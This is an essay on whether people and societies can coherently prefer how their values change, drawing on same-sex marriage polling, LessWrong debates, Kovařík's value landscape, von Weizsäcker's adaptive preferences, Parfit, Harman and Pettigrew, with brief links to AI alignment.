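# Changing social values and our preferences about how they change

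## What it means to have preferences about how values change

A society's values are the things its members treat as important for their own sake, and these values change over decades. People also have preferences about these changes. They welcome some, tolerate others and dread a few. Philosophers, political theorists and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked whether a society, or anyone trying to serve one, should aim at the values people hold today or at a course of change they would approve of.

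American opinion on same-sex marriage is a convenient example because pollsters followed it closely. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), 27% of adults favoured legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% did in 2022, but support had fallen to 65% by May 2026. Most Americans have a view on the issue, and many also have a view on how support rose from 27% to 71%.

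The dispute over the Supreme Court's 5–4 decision in 2015, which made same-sex marriage legal in every state, was partly about how values should change. In a passage of his dissent reprinted in LibreTexts' *Obergefell v. Hodges 576 US (2015)*, Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the people of a state may widen marriage or keep its historic definition. He objected to the Court deciding for them. Supporters had been winning over their fellow citizens, he argued, but now "Five lawyers have closed the debate". Friendly Letter's *The “Hubris” of A “Judicial Putsch”* quotes him as writing that they had lost the chance "to win the true acceptance that comes from persuading their fellow citizens". Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, held that the framers of the Constitution had left later generations a charter to protect "liberty as we learn its meaning", as Teaching American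 History's *Obergefell v. Hodges* recounts. On that reading, the framers expected their successors to understand liberty differently and approved in advance.

Roberts was writing mainly about who may change laws rather than about values, but his remark about true acceptance concerns what citizens come to believe in. He added that "Closing debate tends to close minds." The polls don't show whether he was right. Support was at its peak seven years after the ruling. It later fell, mostly among Republicans, and Gallup links the fall to a conservative campaign against diversity programmes. People can agree about same-sex marriage and still disagree about how the change should come about. Someone who wanted it could share Roberts's regret, while an opponent could think it fair to lose by persuasion.

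### Values, and what only looks like a change in them

A *value* is something a person or society treats as important for its own sake, as opposed to a means to something else. A *value system* is all the values a person or society holds at one time, with their relative weights. Someone who has always cared about both tradition and liberty, and who now puts liberty first, has a new value system without having gained or lost a value. A *value trajectory* is the sequence of value systems that a person or society passes through, together with the processes that lead from one to the next:

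$$V_0 \xrightarrow{\;p_1\;} V_1 \xrightarrow{\;p_2\;} V_2 \xrightarrow{\;p_3\;} \cdots$$

Each $V$ is a value system and each $p$ is a process, such as argument, schooling or coercion. A *preference about value change* is a preference over whole trajectories. It may concern where the values end up, how they get there, or both. Two trajectories can pass through the same value systems and differ only in the processes, and Roberts was complaining about something close to such a difference.

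Much of what people call a change in values is a change in beliefs or circumstances. A parent who stops giving a child a medicine after learning that it is harmful has changed a belief, but valued the child's health all along. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of wanting oranges if and only if the week so far has been all apples. The choice of fruit changes with the circumstances, while the underlying taste, which includes a taste for variety, stays the same.

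Changes of means are harder to tell from changes of value, as a dispute in the comments on Phil Goetz's *Value evolution*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, shows. One commenter argued that people in the past put up with slavery, gladiators and savage punishments because they saw no other way to feed a city, amuse it or keep it in order. A Roman brought to the present would be surprised that we manage without them, but not horrified. Another commenter doubted this, because many people today think that punishing criminals is right for its own sake, and would oppose gentler prisons even if these demonstrably cut crime. The disagreement suggests a test. If people still want the old practice when they have the missing information and another means to the same end, and their circumstances haven't changed, then they value the practice for its own sake.

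The marriage figures are hard to classify by this test. Pacific Standard's *Why Are So Many People Changing Their Mind About Same-Sex Marriage?* reports the reasons people gave. A third mentioned knowing someone gay, lesbian or bisexual. A quarter said that they had grown up or thought about it more, and nearly as many said that they were moving with the times, or that people's freedom to do as they want mattered more than restricting marriage. Someone who dropped a false belief about gay people after meeting a gay colleague changed a belief, while someone who decided that freedom outweighs tradition changed their values, at least in how much weight they gave each one. Moving with the times could be either, or just conformity. So the polls record a change in opinion about a policy, but how much of it reflects a change in values is unknown.

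In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker famously tried to explain every apparent change of values in this way. They argued that people who stop wearing last decade's jackets still have the same taste for social distinction, but now need different jackets to satisfy it. The method works on nearly any example if one may posit a deep enough constant desire. This is a weakness, because a fixed desire for "distinction" or "pleasure" that fits whatever a person takes up next tells us very little about that person.

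### A fixed target or a trajectory

If people's values really do change, there are two ways to understand what someone who cares about people's values should care about.

One view treats values as fixed, so the task is to discover a value system $V_0$ and serve it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) say that much of the research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, assumes this view. They propose focusing instead on how values change over time. They divide people's preferences into four layers (momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values), all of which change with age, experience and the tools people use. They therefore want the process of change to stay coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in knowledge and protected against manipulation.

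The fixed target is attractive because it is definite and takes its authority from people who exist. Under it, nobody can override us on the ground that we would eventually have agreed. But people care about more than getting what they now value. Voorhoeve, writing on how to measure welfare, observes that if we judge a change in someone's preferences only by how well her future preferences would be satisfied, we leave out her present interest in shaping them. She may mind very much about becoming someone who is content with little, even if she would be content after the change.

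The two pictures also have different practical implications. An institution that took the American values of 1996 as its permanent target would have had to treat every later departure from them as an error, whereas one that considered the trajectory would have asked how the departures came about. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) contains a position somewhere between the two. It points out that social norms shift with culture, institutions and material conditions, and discusses a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to align AI with principles that result from a fair process. That proposal fixes one of the $p$'s and leaves the $V$'s open.

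### Can anyone want their own values to change?

All this assumes that preferences about value change make sense, which Goetz denied. *Value evolution* mostly argues against the hope that human values would settle down if people knew more and reflected longer. In passing, it also claims that no society could have evidence that its values had improved. Goetz reasoned that if a society agreed that some other values were superior, "they would already have those values."

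In reply, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, asked whether Goetz would grant that a person can have reflective preferences about how his values should change. Christiano would not want an antagonist to alter his values, but he would want them to change if he thought for a long time and decided that he valued something different. If he can rank future changes this way, he can also rank past ones, so some processes of change count as good and others as bad.

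Goetz said that a preference about how your values should change means you have conflicting values, probably because the conscious part of you values one thing and the unconscious part another. He compared this to people who say they wish they could eat less, whose minds want less food while their bodies want more.

A third commenter thought that the two were using "way" differently. Goetz's reply holds if "the way my values should change" refers to the *direction* of change, and Christiano's point holds if it refers to the *method*. The commenter argued that people cannot consistently want to start valuing fish more, since anyone who wanted that wholeheartedly would already be eating more fish. But they can want to start eating whatever is recommended by good nutritional studies they haven't yet seen. The commenter conceded that this kind of improvement is open only to instrumental values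 and to final values that are inconsistent with each other.

The distinction answers Goetz for one half of Christiano's example, the drug that rewrites a person's values. Someone whose values are in perfect harmony would still object to taking it, and no inner conflict explains her objection. If anything, the harmony makes it stronger. So not every preference about value change reveals a conflict. Goetz could reply that she merely wants to keep the values she has. But then she should also object to long thought if it might change them, and Christiano's claim was that a person can reject the drug and welcome long thought.

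Welcoming change is harder to explain. Why would a woman with no conflict among her values be glad to see reflection alter them? The nutritional example doesn't help much here, because it concerns a change of belief about the means to health. A better answer is that values can have gaps. People meet questions they never considered and have no settled attitude about, such as what we owe to a mind unlike any we have met, and having no view is different from having two that clash. Someone can want a gap to be filled by long thought and not by an antagonist, without knowing what view will result. The commenter therefore conceded more than necessary.

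Goetz's point about direction is also weaker than it looks. Another commenter brought up the admirers of Sparta, who for over two thousand years have wished that they valued courage and discipline as much as the Spartans did. They would take a pill to make themselves do so, but no such pill exists, so they still value courage less than they would like to. Goetz may call this a conflict, and it probably is one, but a person in conflict can still have a view about which side ought to win. His diagnosis explains where their preference comes from, but they still have the preference. Their example also contradicts the claim that people who judged other values superior would already have them.

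Preferences about the direction of value change can't always be separated in practice from preferences about the means. If Christiano knew beforehand that his long period of thought would end in a taste for cruelty, he might well stop approving of the thinking. Someone with a preference like his usually has some expectation about where a good process leads.

### Whether these preferences are the real fixed values

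A critic can accept all of this and still argue that the target is fixed. On this view, Christiano's final value is that change should come from reflection without interference. He would not want that value to change, and anything he would let reflection revise was never a final value. If $R$ is a person's ranking of trajectories, then $R$ is the critic's fixed target.

The philosopher Agnes Callard offers the critic some support in *Can We Change Values?*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with the economist Robin Hanson. She says that if you doubt your values because they might be wrong, you already value their being right. You can clearly ask whether one value serves another that you are holding fixed. For example, she loves buying pretty dresses, but she also wants there to be room for her in her bedroom. Kanwal and Tran's requirements also fit the critic's description. They allow preferences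 to change in any direction as long as the process stays coherent, endorsed and free of manipulation, but the requirements themselves stay fixed.

But in Callard's example, the value is held fixed only on that occasion. Next month she could start from her love of dresses and ask whether she really needs the floor space. Every criticism of a value relies on some value that the critic isn't questioning, but it doesn't follow that they all rely on the same one.

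A person can also replace $R$ in a way that $R$ supports. Imagine a woman who trusts solitary reflection above any other way of changing her mind. After years of it, she concludes that solitude has made her callous and that she should give more weight to the advice of people around her. She approved of that step under her original ranking, $R_0$, because she took it by reflection. Under her new ranking, $R_1$, she may approve of changes that she would have rejected before. No single standard has lasted throughout her life. The critic can say that her fixed value all along was "whatever I reach by steps that meet my standard at the time", but that restates the trajectory picture in terms of targets. It also repeats Stigler and Becker's method, with the constant moved one level up.

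So the objection mostly restates the picture rather than defeating it, and what a person would do in response matters more than the restatement. A guardian told to protect $V_0$ has a reason to keep people from thinking too hard, whereas one told to protect $R_0$ has a reason to defend their thinking and keep the antagonist out.

The critic is right that some people have a ranking they would never allow to be revised (nothing is ever to talk me out of hating cruelty). They do have a fixed final value in the full sense, and a trajectory can contain such fixed points. The critic is also right that anyone who has to act now must act on some present version of $R$, which is a substantive commitment that others may reject. A wish held at a single moment, such as "I want to be able to follow my different tastes at different times", can in theory cover later changes. In practice people are often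 wrong about what they will want tomorrow, which *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* takes as a strong argument for assessing preferences over time.

### When the subject is a society

Christiano was speaking of one mind that does the thinking and then lives with the result. A society has no such mind.

A society's values can change because its members are replaced. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) distinguishes a change in who the relevant people are from a change in what those people value, and says that societal value change takes years, decades or even centuries. Over that time, turnover alone can shift a society's values a lot. If a society consists of two generations of equal size, and 30% of the older and 60% of the younger hold some value, then 45% hold it overall. If the older generation then dies and 80% of the generation that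 replaces it hold the value, the overall figure rises to 70% without anyone having changed their mind. Support for same-sex marriage in the US grew both through replacement and through people changing their minds. Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) attributed much of the shift to the arrival of the Millennial generation, and also found that 14% of all Americans had changed their minds in favour. When a value spreads only through replacement, nobody has moved from the old value to the new one by reflection, so Christiano's test of long thought can't be applied.

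Members of a country also disagree about both the issue and the change. In October 2022, 61% of people surveyed by Pew Research Center said legal same-sex marriage was good for society, and 37% said it was bad. By 2026, according to Gallup, 87% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans favoured it. A country therefore does have the conflicting values that Goetz diagnoses, though the diagnosis is doubtful for a single person.

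Disagreement can also leave a society without a coherent preference about how its values change, even when each member has one. For example, three groups of equal size might be considering no change, change by court ruling, and change by persuasion.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters in a hurry | Court ruling | Persuasion | No change |
| Believers in persuasion | Persuasion | No change | Court ruling |
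| Opponents | No change | Court ruling | Persuasion |

The opponents prefer a ruling to persuasion because a ruling leaves their neighbours' convictions alone and a later court can reverse it. Two of the three groups prefer the ruling to persuasion, two prefer persuasion to no change, and two prefer no change to the ruling. Whichever course the society takes, a majority would have preferred another. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in the eighteenth century, and they can also arise in preferences about how values change.

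One of the LessWrong commenters allowed that a person can perhaps have preferences about her future values, but said that moral change is slow and asked whether Socrates would have predicted universal suffrage. Someone replied that Plato imagined women voting, and someone else that imagining a thing isn't the same as bringing it about. The first commenter's doubt applies mainly to preferences about the direction of change. A society can have preferences about the means of change without foreseeing the results, and can write rules for its own revision. A constitution does this when it sets out how later generations may amend it. The members still have to agree on what the rules permit, and the Supreme Court justices split five to four over this in 2015.

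## Judging a change from before and from after

When a person's values change, their preference about that change may change too. At twenty, a man may dread becoming someone who cares mostly about his garden, but at sixty he may be entirely happy that he has. *Prospective endorsement* is approval of a change based on the values held before it, and *retrospective endorsement* is approval based on the values held after it. The gardener's change has only retrospective endorsement. Anyone who calls a change "endorsed" should therefore say from which standpoint. Philosophers and economists disagree about which standpoint should count.

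### Scoring one value system from another

Vojtěch Kovařík sets out a simple model in the LessWrong post *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)*. He imagines a space of every possible value system, from Alice's and Bob's to a hunter-gatherer's or an alien's, with similar systems close together. Someone who holds one of these systems can score all the others. If you had to use a magic button to adopt one of two systems and stick with it, the one you would pick has the higher score. A single function, $f(i, j)$, gives the desirability of value system $j$ to someone who holds $i$. When people move to another system, they also rescore all the rest, which is why Kovařík calls the landscape shifting.

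People don't always give their own system the top score. A meat-eater, for example, may wish he were a vegan but be unable to become one. Someone who holds $i$ endorses a change to $j$ prospectively if she scores $j$ above $i$, so that $f(i,j) > f(i,i)$. Once she holds $j$, she endorses the change retrospectively if she still scores $j$ above $i$, so that $f(j,j) > f(j,i)$. She may therefore endorse a change both prospectively and retrospectively, only prospectively, only retrospectively, or not at all.

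| | Glad afterwards | Sorry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved beforehand** | Leela, who wants to be a vegan, becomes one and is pleased | Morty, who wants to be a vegan, becomes one and regrets it |
| **Rejected beforehand** | The gardener | A soldier who feared that war would make him callous, finds that it has, and would go back if he could |

Leela and Morty are Kovařík's examples. Leela's earlier and later selves agree, as do the soldier's. Morty's and the gardener's disagree, and the model doesn't determine which self is right.

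Large social changes often resemble the gardener's, and the shift in American opinion on same-sex marriage may be an example. But successful indoctrination would produce the same pattern of scores, because the scores don't measure the processes that lead from one value system to the next. Kovařík accepts this. He writes that we need to go beyond the model to explain how the abolition of slavery differs from brainwashing, since the model can only describe what the two have in common.

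Kovařík also describes *stable points* in the landscape, where the holder of a value system sees every small change as a loss, and *attractors*, which are stable points that people move towards from anywhere in a wider region. A value system can be either without being good. For example, a contented fanatic may be at a stable point, and his sect's creed may be an attractor if the sect is good at recruiting.

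Someone who wants human values to settle down could look for the stable point that seems best by our present values, ignore our present values and look for the one whose holders rate it most highly, or try to find a compromise. Ignoring our present values would favour fanatics if they rated their own values highly enough. It would also require comparing a fanatic's rating of his own values with a doubter's rating of hers, and Kovařík's button only ranks systems from one standpoint at a time. Using our present values avoids both difficulties, but there may be no stable point that seems like an improvement by those values. In that case, every lasting change would be a dilemma. Kovařík hopes that people who disagree about this can at least agree that both situations are possible and then argue about which one we are in.

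### Steps that everyone approves of

Suppose that value systems lie on a line and have the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that

$$f(i,j) = 2(j-i) - (j-i)^2.$$

This formula is only an illustration. It describes people who would like their values to move a little in one direction, but who dislike large moves. Everyone scores their own system at 0 and the next one along at $2 - 1 = +1$, so everyone approves of taking one more step. But someone who holds system 0 gives the systems further along these scores:

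| System | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from system 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −3 | −8 |

She approved each of the four steps when she took it, but she ends up with values she would have rejected at the start. She won't want to go back, because someone who holds system 4 scores system 0 at $2(-4) - 16 = -24$.

Requiring both kinds of endorsement would not prevent this, because every step in the chain already has both. Someone who has just moved from 0 to 1 scores a return to 0 at −3, so she is glad she moved. The problem appears only when we compare the ends of the chain. The chain also has no stable point, so the reasoning that took her to system 4 takes her on to system 10, which she would originally have scored at −80.

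Part of the explanation is that Kovařík's button offers a system to adopt *and stick with*, so the score of +1 for system 1 is a score for staying there. If moving to system 1 will make her want system 2, then staying at 1 isn't really an option, and the first step leads her to whatever system is at the end of the chain. If she foresees this, she should either refuse the first step or find a way to stop after it.

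In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, which discusses ways to stop a gradual slide, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. He is then offered a million dollars for a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and the money could save lives. Suppose he is willing to go down to 95% and no further. After five pills, the Gandhi who decides about the sixth cares slightly less about pacifism than the original did, and would be comfortable at 90%. If every Gandhi tolerates a further 5%, he eventually becomes a murderer.

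Unlike the people in the numerical example, Gandhi never wants the change for its own sake, but accepts it for the money. In Kovařík's own example of *value drift*, the person is indifferent to each small change, and the changes add up to a large one that nobody chose. People can end up with values they would have rejected by wanting each step, by being paid to take it, or by not minding it.

Alexander's remedy is to set a limit in advance. The original Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence because it is set at a Schelling point, an arbitrary place that people treat as special. He recommends the same approach for himself when he plays a computer game late at night. Midnight works as a limit because it is a natural stopping point, whereas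 at 12:01 there is no obvious reason to choose 12:10 over 12:20.

The remedy works only if the penalty threatens something the changed person still cares about. The friend's threat deters 95%-Gandhi because he still wants his possessions, but it wouldn't if the pills also made him indifferent to property. A limit is also only as good as the judgement of the person who sets it. Alexander notes that 95%-Gandhi is eager to set his own fence at 90%. The original Gandhi's fence holds because he set it first.

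Alexander says a society faces a slippery slope when a policy changes people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. He suspects that the Catholic Church keeps some traditional practices because it fears that giving them up would weaken respect for tradition in general. As a counterexample, he notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular opinions more widely, perhaps because the exception has become a fence of its own. So even when a chain of acceptable steps could lead somewhere terrible, it won't necessarily do so.

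### Improvements that cannot lead back to the start

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, asked when a chain of approved steps counts as progress. Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the economy also shapes those preferences, the standard changes with the thing being judged. For example, a person may prefer whichever of two ways of life they are used to. Von Weizsäcker proposed asking instead which ways of life a person can reach through a series of improvements. This works only if the improvements never lead back to an earlier way of life, because then every way of life in the circle would count as better than every other.

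His theory concerns what one person consumes rather than what she values for its own sake. It assumes that her preferences change once she has lived with a basket of goods for long enough to get used to it. An *improving sequence* is a series of baskets in which the person, once used to each basket, prefers the next one. Her preferences are *adaptive*, in his sense, if whenever she would prefer $y$ to $x$ while used to $x$, she would also prefer $y$ to $x$ once used to $y$. For example, if you live in Berlin and would rather live in Paris, you will still prefer Paris after getting used to living there. (Philosophers more often use "adaptive preference" to mean a preference that people form by unconsciously adjusting to what is available.) In Kovařík's terms, the condition means that prospective endorsement guarantees retrospective endorsement. It excludes people like Morty, but not people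 like the gardener.

Von Weizsäcker proved that with adaptive preferences no improving sequence can lead back to its start, under three assumptions:

- *Continuity*: slight changes in the baskets or in the preferences don't overturn a strict preference.
- *Non-satiation*: people always prefer a basket with more of every good.
- *Regularity*: an indifference curve joins the baskets that a person finds equally good. If two different sets of preferences give two curves through the same basket, the curves either coincide or meet only at that basket.

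When there are more than two goods, he also assumes that if a person can get from $x$ to $z$ by improvements that stop at $y$, she can also do so by stopping at some mixture of $x$ and $z$.

The general proof is long, but he gives a short one that replaces these assumptions with a stronger one. Suppose that we can measure utility on a single scale, and that a basket gives the most utility to people who are used to it. Writing $U(x; q)$ for the utility of basket $x$ to someone with preferences $q$, we have

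$$U(x_0;\rho(x_0)) < U(x_1;\rho(x_0)) \le U(x_1;\rho(x_1)) < U(x_2;\rho(x_1)) \le U(x_2;\rho(x_2)) < \cdots$$

The strict inequalities hold because each step is an improvement, and the others hold because getting used to a basket never lowers its utility. A person who is used to her present basket therefore gets more utility from it than she got from any earlier basket when she was used to that one. These steps can't bring her back to $x_0$, because $x_0$ would then have to give her more utility than it did before.

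Without such assumptions, the result can fail. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three baskets:

| Used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Each row is a consistent ranking and the preferences are adaptive, but the person happily moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. The assumptions that exclude this are reasonable for quantities of bread and wine, but much less so for value systems. It's unclear what "more of everything" would mean when giving more weight to liberty means giving less to tradition, and there may be no mixture halfway between two religions. So the theorem doesn't rule out a society that moves from order to liberty to equality and back to order, approving of every move.

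Von Weizsäcker also proved a converse. If no improving sequence is circular, and a person's long-run choices don't depend on her initial preferences, then her preferences are adaptive, and there is a fixed function $Q$ such that $Q(y) > Q(x)$ exactly when an improving sequence leads from $x$ to $y$. In his 2005 preprint, he argues that economists can also evaluate improving sequences when people influence each other's preferences. He takes $Q(y) > Q(x)$ to mean that $y$ is in a sense better than $x$, even for someone who would refuse to jump straight from $x$ to $y$. To support this, he adds an "Improvement Axiom", which states that people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their preferences will change on the way, as long as they expect not to return to the start.

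Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, points out that this axiom is about preferences between whole sequences, while the rest of the theory concerns preferences between baskets. That makes the axiom a claim about people's preferences about value change. Vanberg finds the claim plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but less so for someone developing a taste for alcohol or tobacco. He also worries that if $Q$ shows what is truly better for people, government officials could use it to justify forcing them to the end of the sequence, as a parent might force a child to practise.

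The numerical example supports his worry. Its preferences are adaptive and its chain never circles, so $Q$ ranks system 4 above system 0, although someone who holds system 0 scores system 4 at −8. Gandhi's pills have the same structure, and $Q$ would rank the rich murderer above the pacifist. The lack of cycles gives a chain a direction but doesn't show that the direction is good.

Von Weizsäcker himself wanted to defend free choice. He thinks one virtue of markets is that entrepreneurs can introduce things most people would have voted against and later come to like. But the majority's eventual approval isn't enough to justify such a change, because coercion can produce that approval too. Vanberg suggests that if we care about freedom, we don't need a single ranking of outcomes and can let people choose. This is good advice for governments, but a person who has to choose still needs to know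 whether to go by the values she has now or the values she expects to have.

### Binding a later self

Some people want to judge a change in their values by the values they have now. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade as he grows older. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as someone else. Years later he does ask, and she has to decide whether to follow his earlier wishes or his present ones.

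Many readers feel that she should keep the promise. She made it to the young man, and if the older man is in some sense a different person, he can't release her from it. That seems to support giving authority to earlier values.

But much of the case's force comes from our sympathy with the socialist's cause. Imagine a young miser who expects to become soft-hearted and makes his wife promise to stop him giving anything away. When he is sixty and wants to feed his starving tenants, few of us would want her to stop him. Both husbands bound themselves in the same way, but we approve of the socialist's early values and the miser's later ones. The interests of the peasants and tenants also count, whatever either man wants. So the case doesn't show that earlier values should take priority because they are earlier.

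Another weakness of the Russian's arrangement is that it stops him from acting on what he learns, as well as from abandoning his ideals. By fifty, he may have found out that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. A more careful young man would ask his wife to refuse unless he later gave her a reason that he would have accepted when he was young. This would protect his ideals from comfort and habit but still let him respond to new facts.

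### Why expecting to be glad can mislead

Other people judge a change by how they expect to feel afterwards. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. This seems sensible, but the same reasoning leads to strange conclusions in other cases. A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking about having a baby can predict that if she does, she will love the child and be glad that it exists. Most of us don't think it follows that she should have a baby now. Harman also imagines parents who could give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. They know that if they don't, he will grow up to be a happy man whose character, friends and interests owe a lot to his deafness. They will love the person he has become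 and won't wish that he were someone else. By the same reasoning, they should decline the implant.

Harman sets aside cases in which the later gladness would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. If a drug would lead you to make terrible choices and be delighted with them, nobody thinks your delight is a reason to take it. But the young mother and the parents aren't deluded, and it is reasonable to love one's child and be glad he exists.

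The reasoning must still go wrong somewhere, because in these cases people will be glad whichever option they choose. If the girl waits until she is twenty-five, she will love the child she has then. If expected gladness showed what she should do, she should both have a baby now and wait. This is von Weizsäcker's difficulty with A and B again. People can also expect to regret whichever option they choose. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the result poor and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had, so a test of retrospective endorsement rules out both options.

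Harman formulates a principle that might explain why such reasoning appeals to us, which she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably believe that you will later have a reasonable preference, and that you won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate things, you should have that preference now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs because they regard your future self as a kind of expert. For example, if you know that tomorrow you will reasonably believe that it's going to snow, you may as well believe it today.

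The comparison with beliefs works for the paper but not for the baby. Harman already wants to finish her paper, and her values don't change overnight, so the thought that she'll be glad tomorrow only reminds her of what she cares about now. But the girl would be glad because she loved a particular child, and that love would give her a new reason rather than show that she had overlooked one. We should defer to our later selves when they know more about what we value, but it's much less clear that we should when they simply value something else.

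Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves is harder to classify. She doesn't mind being what others would call lazy, and she likes her habit of challenging authority, but she predicts that the army would make her tough and obedient and that she would come to value both. She grants that this prediction may seem to justify enlisting, but she rejects that reasoning. If she had always half wished to be tougher, her later gladness would count for more, because the change would partly fulfil a wish she already had.

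Often people don't even know how they would feel. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences such as becoming a parent. She calls them *personally transformative* when they change what people value. She argues that they can also be impossible to imagine beforehand, in which case a woman who has never had a child can't work out how much she would value having one. She could ask parents, or read surveys, although people often misjudge how much they will change. Paul objects that someone who decides a thing like this by statistics isn't really deciding from her own point of view. Her suggestion is that people might choose such an experience for the sake of discovery, because they want to find out who they would become. (Agnes Callard describes a more gradual route, on which people work their way towards values that they can't yet fully appreciate.)

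Wanting to find out who you would become is a preference about value change that doesn't depend on knowing where the change will lead. It's a respectable reason to have a child but a poor reason to take Gandhi's pill, so it needs some limit on who you are willing to become. Prospective parents can also ask millions of people who already have children, while a society that is the first to undergo some change in its values has nobody to ask.

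### Giving weight to every self

Pettigrew took up the subject because he had spent over a decade unable to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends, but he had watched other people become parents and start to value time with their children more than time with friends. Should he choose by his current ranking or by the one he would probably acquire?

He proposes that we treat a person as a group of selves who hold different values at different times. The present self makes the decision, but on behalf of the whole group. To evaluate the possible outcomes, Pettigrew combines the person's current beliefs about what is likely to happen with a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. If $u_k(o)$ is the utility that self $k$ gives to outcome $o$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that self, then

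$$U(o) = \sum_k w_k\,u_k(o), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

One of his examples resembles Parfit's Russian. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision later. He likes the idea now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that signing (option A) scores 10 by his present values and 2 by his later ones, while keeping the money (option B) scores 4 and 9. If his present values have weight $w$ and his later ones the rest, he should sign only if

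$$10w + 2(1-w) > 4w + 9(1-w),$$

which means that $w > 7/13$, or about 54%. With equal weights he should keep the money, by 6.5 to 6.

Giving weight to past selves can change the result. Suppose Fernando was even keener on charity as a student, and would have scored signing at 8 and keeping the money at 3. If his student values get a weight of 20% and his present and later values get 40% each, signing wins by 6.4 to 5.8.

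These results depend on a common scale for different selves. If we had measured Fernando's later utilities in units half the size, his later scores would be 4 and 18, and he would need to give his present values a weight of more than 70% before he should sign. The threshold would have moved without any change in his later preferences. We can't use Kovařík's button to work out which units are right. Someone who uses Pettigrew's method needs a way to compare how much different selves care, just as a government needs a way to compare different citizens' welfare before adding it up.

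Letting each self favour itself also causes a problem. If Fernando gives 60% of the weight to his present values, he should sign, by 6.8 to 6. When he retires and gives 60% to the values he has then, he will think he should have kept the money, by 7 to 5.2. Both selves use the same rule, but they disagree because "present" refers to different values at each time. If he gave each period of his life a permanent weight, his selves would agree, but he couldn't give extra weight to whatever he values at the time.

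### What could fix the weights

In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew argues that something like a moral duty limits how we may set the weights. Our decisions affect our future selves, so we have to give their values some weight. If our past selves made sacrifices that put us where we are, we may owe them something too. He allows us to give our present values somewhat more weight, and he doesn't think these duties determine the exact weights. On his view, it can be rational to adopt a child even if you don't currently want one, because of what you would value as a parent.

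The idea that we owe a debt to our past selves is more attractive when those selves made sacrifices. Someone who gave up her twenties to train as a surgeon, and who loses interest in medicine the week she qualifies, may feel she owes it to her younger self to try the job for a while. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and now wants only to study particle physics. Unless she gave something up for music, it's hard to see what she owes her younger self.

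Another idea is to give more weight to the selves who are psychologically closer to us now. Parfit thought that people may care less about their later selves when few psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, link them. This would explain why it seems reasonable for Fernando to discount the opinions of a man thirty years older. But it gives the least weight to the selves who would change the most. That seems right if Gandhi is considering the murder pill. If you are deciding whether to have a child, though, the more parenthood would transform you, the less your opinion as a parent would count, even though you may be a parent for fifty years.

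We could also weight each self by how long it lasts and lives with the results. That suits decisions about pensions and careers. But for a young person, the preferences of selves who don't exist yet would then settle nearly every decision. It also implies that the Russian should keep his estates if he expects to be conservative for most of his life.

None of these proposals depends on how the later values came about. Suppose a company offers Fernando a treatment that will make his retired self delighted to have kept the money. His later values will then score that option at 90 instead of 9, so he should sign only if his present values have a weight of more than 88/94, or about 94%. The treatment gives him no new information and does nothing for his children. It only makes his future self very easily pleased, and the average counts that pleasure in full. We could refuse to count the pleasure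 because the treatment is a kind of manipulation, but then the weights would depend on a judgement about which ways of changing people's values are acceptable, and the average can't supply that judgement.

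## What we would value under better conditions

If a company's treatment makes the retired Fernando delighted to have kept his money, his delight is little evidence of whether he chose well. We could instead ask what he would approve of if he knew more and had longer to think. *Idealised endorsement* is the approval that the people concerned would give under better conditions like these.

People already reason like this in small matters. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on a website about AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice. You find none in the refrigerator, but there is lemonade, so you bring that, because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know. Idealising theories apply the same reasoning to values. Let $C$ stand for the better conditions, and $C(V_0)$ for the value system that someone who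 now holds $V_0$ would have under them. In Kovařík's notation, a change from $V_0$ to $V_1$ has idealised endorsement if

$$f(C(V_0), V_1) > f(C(V_0), V_0).$$

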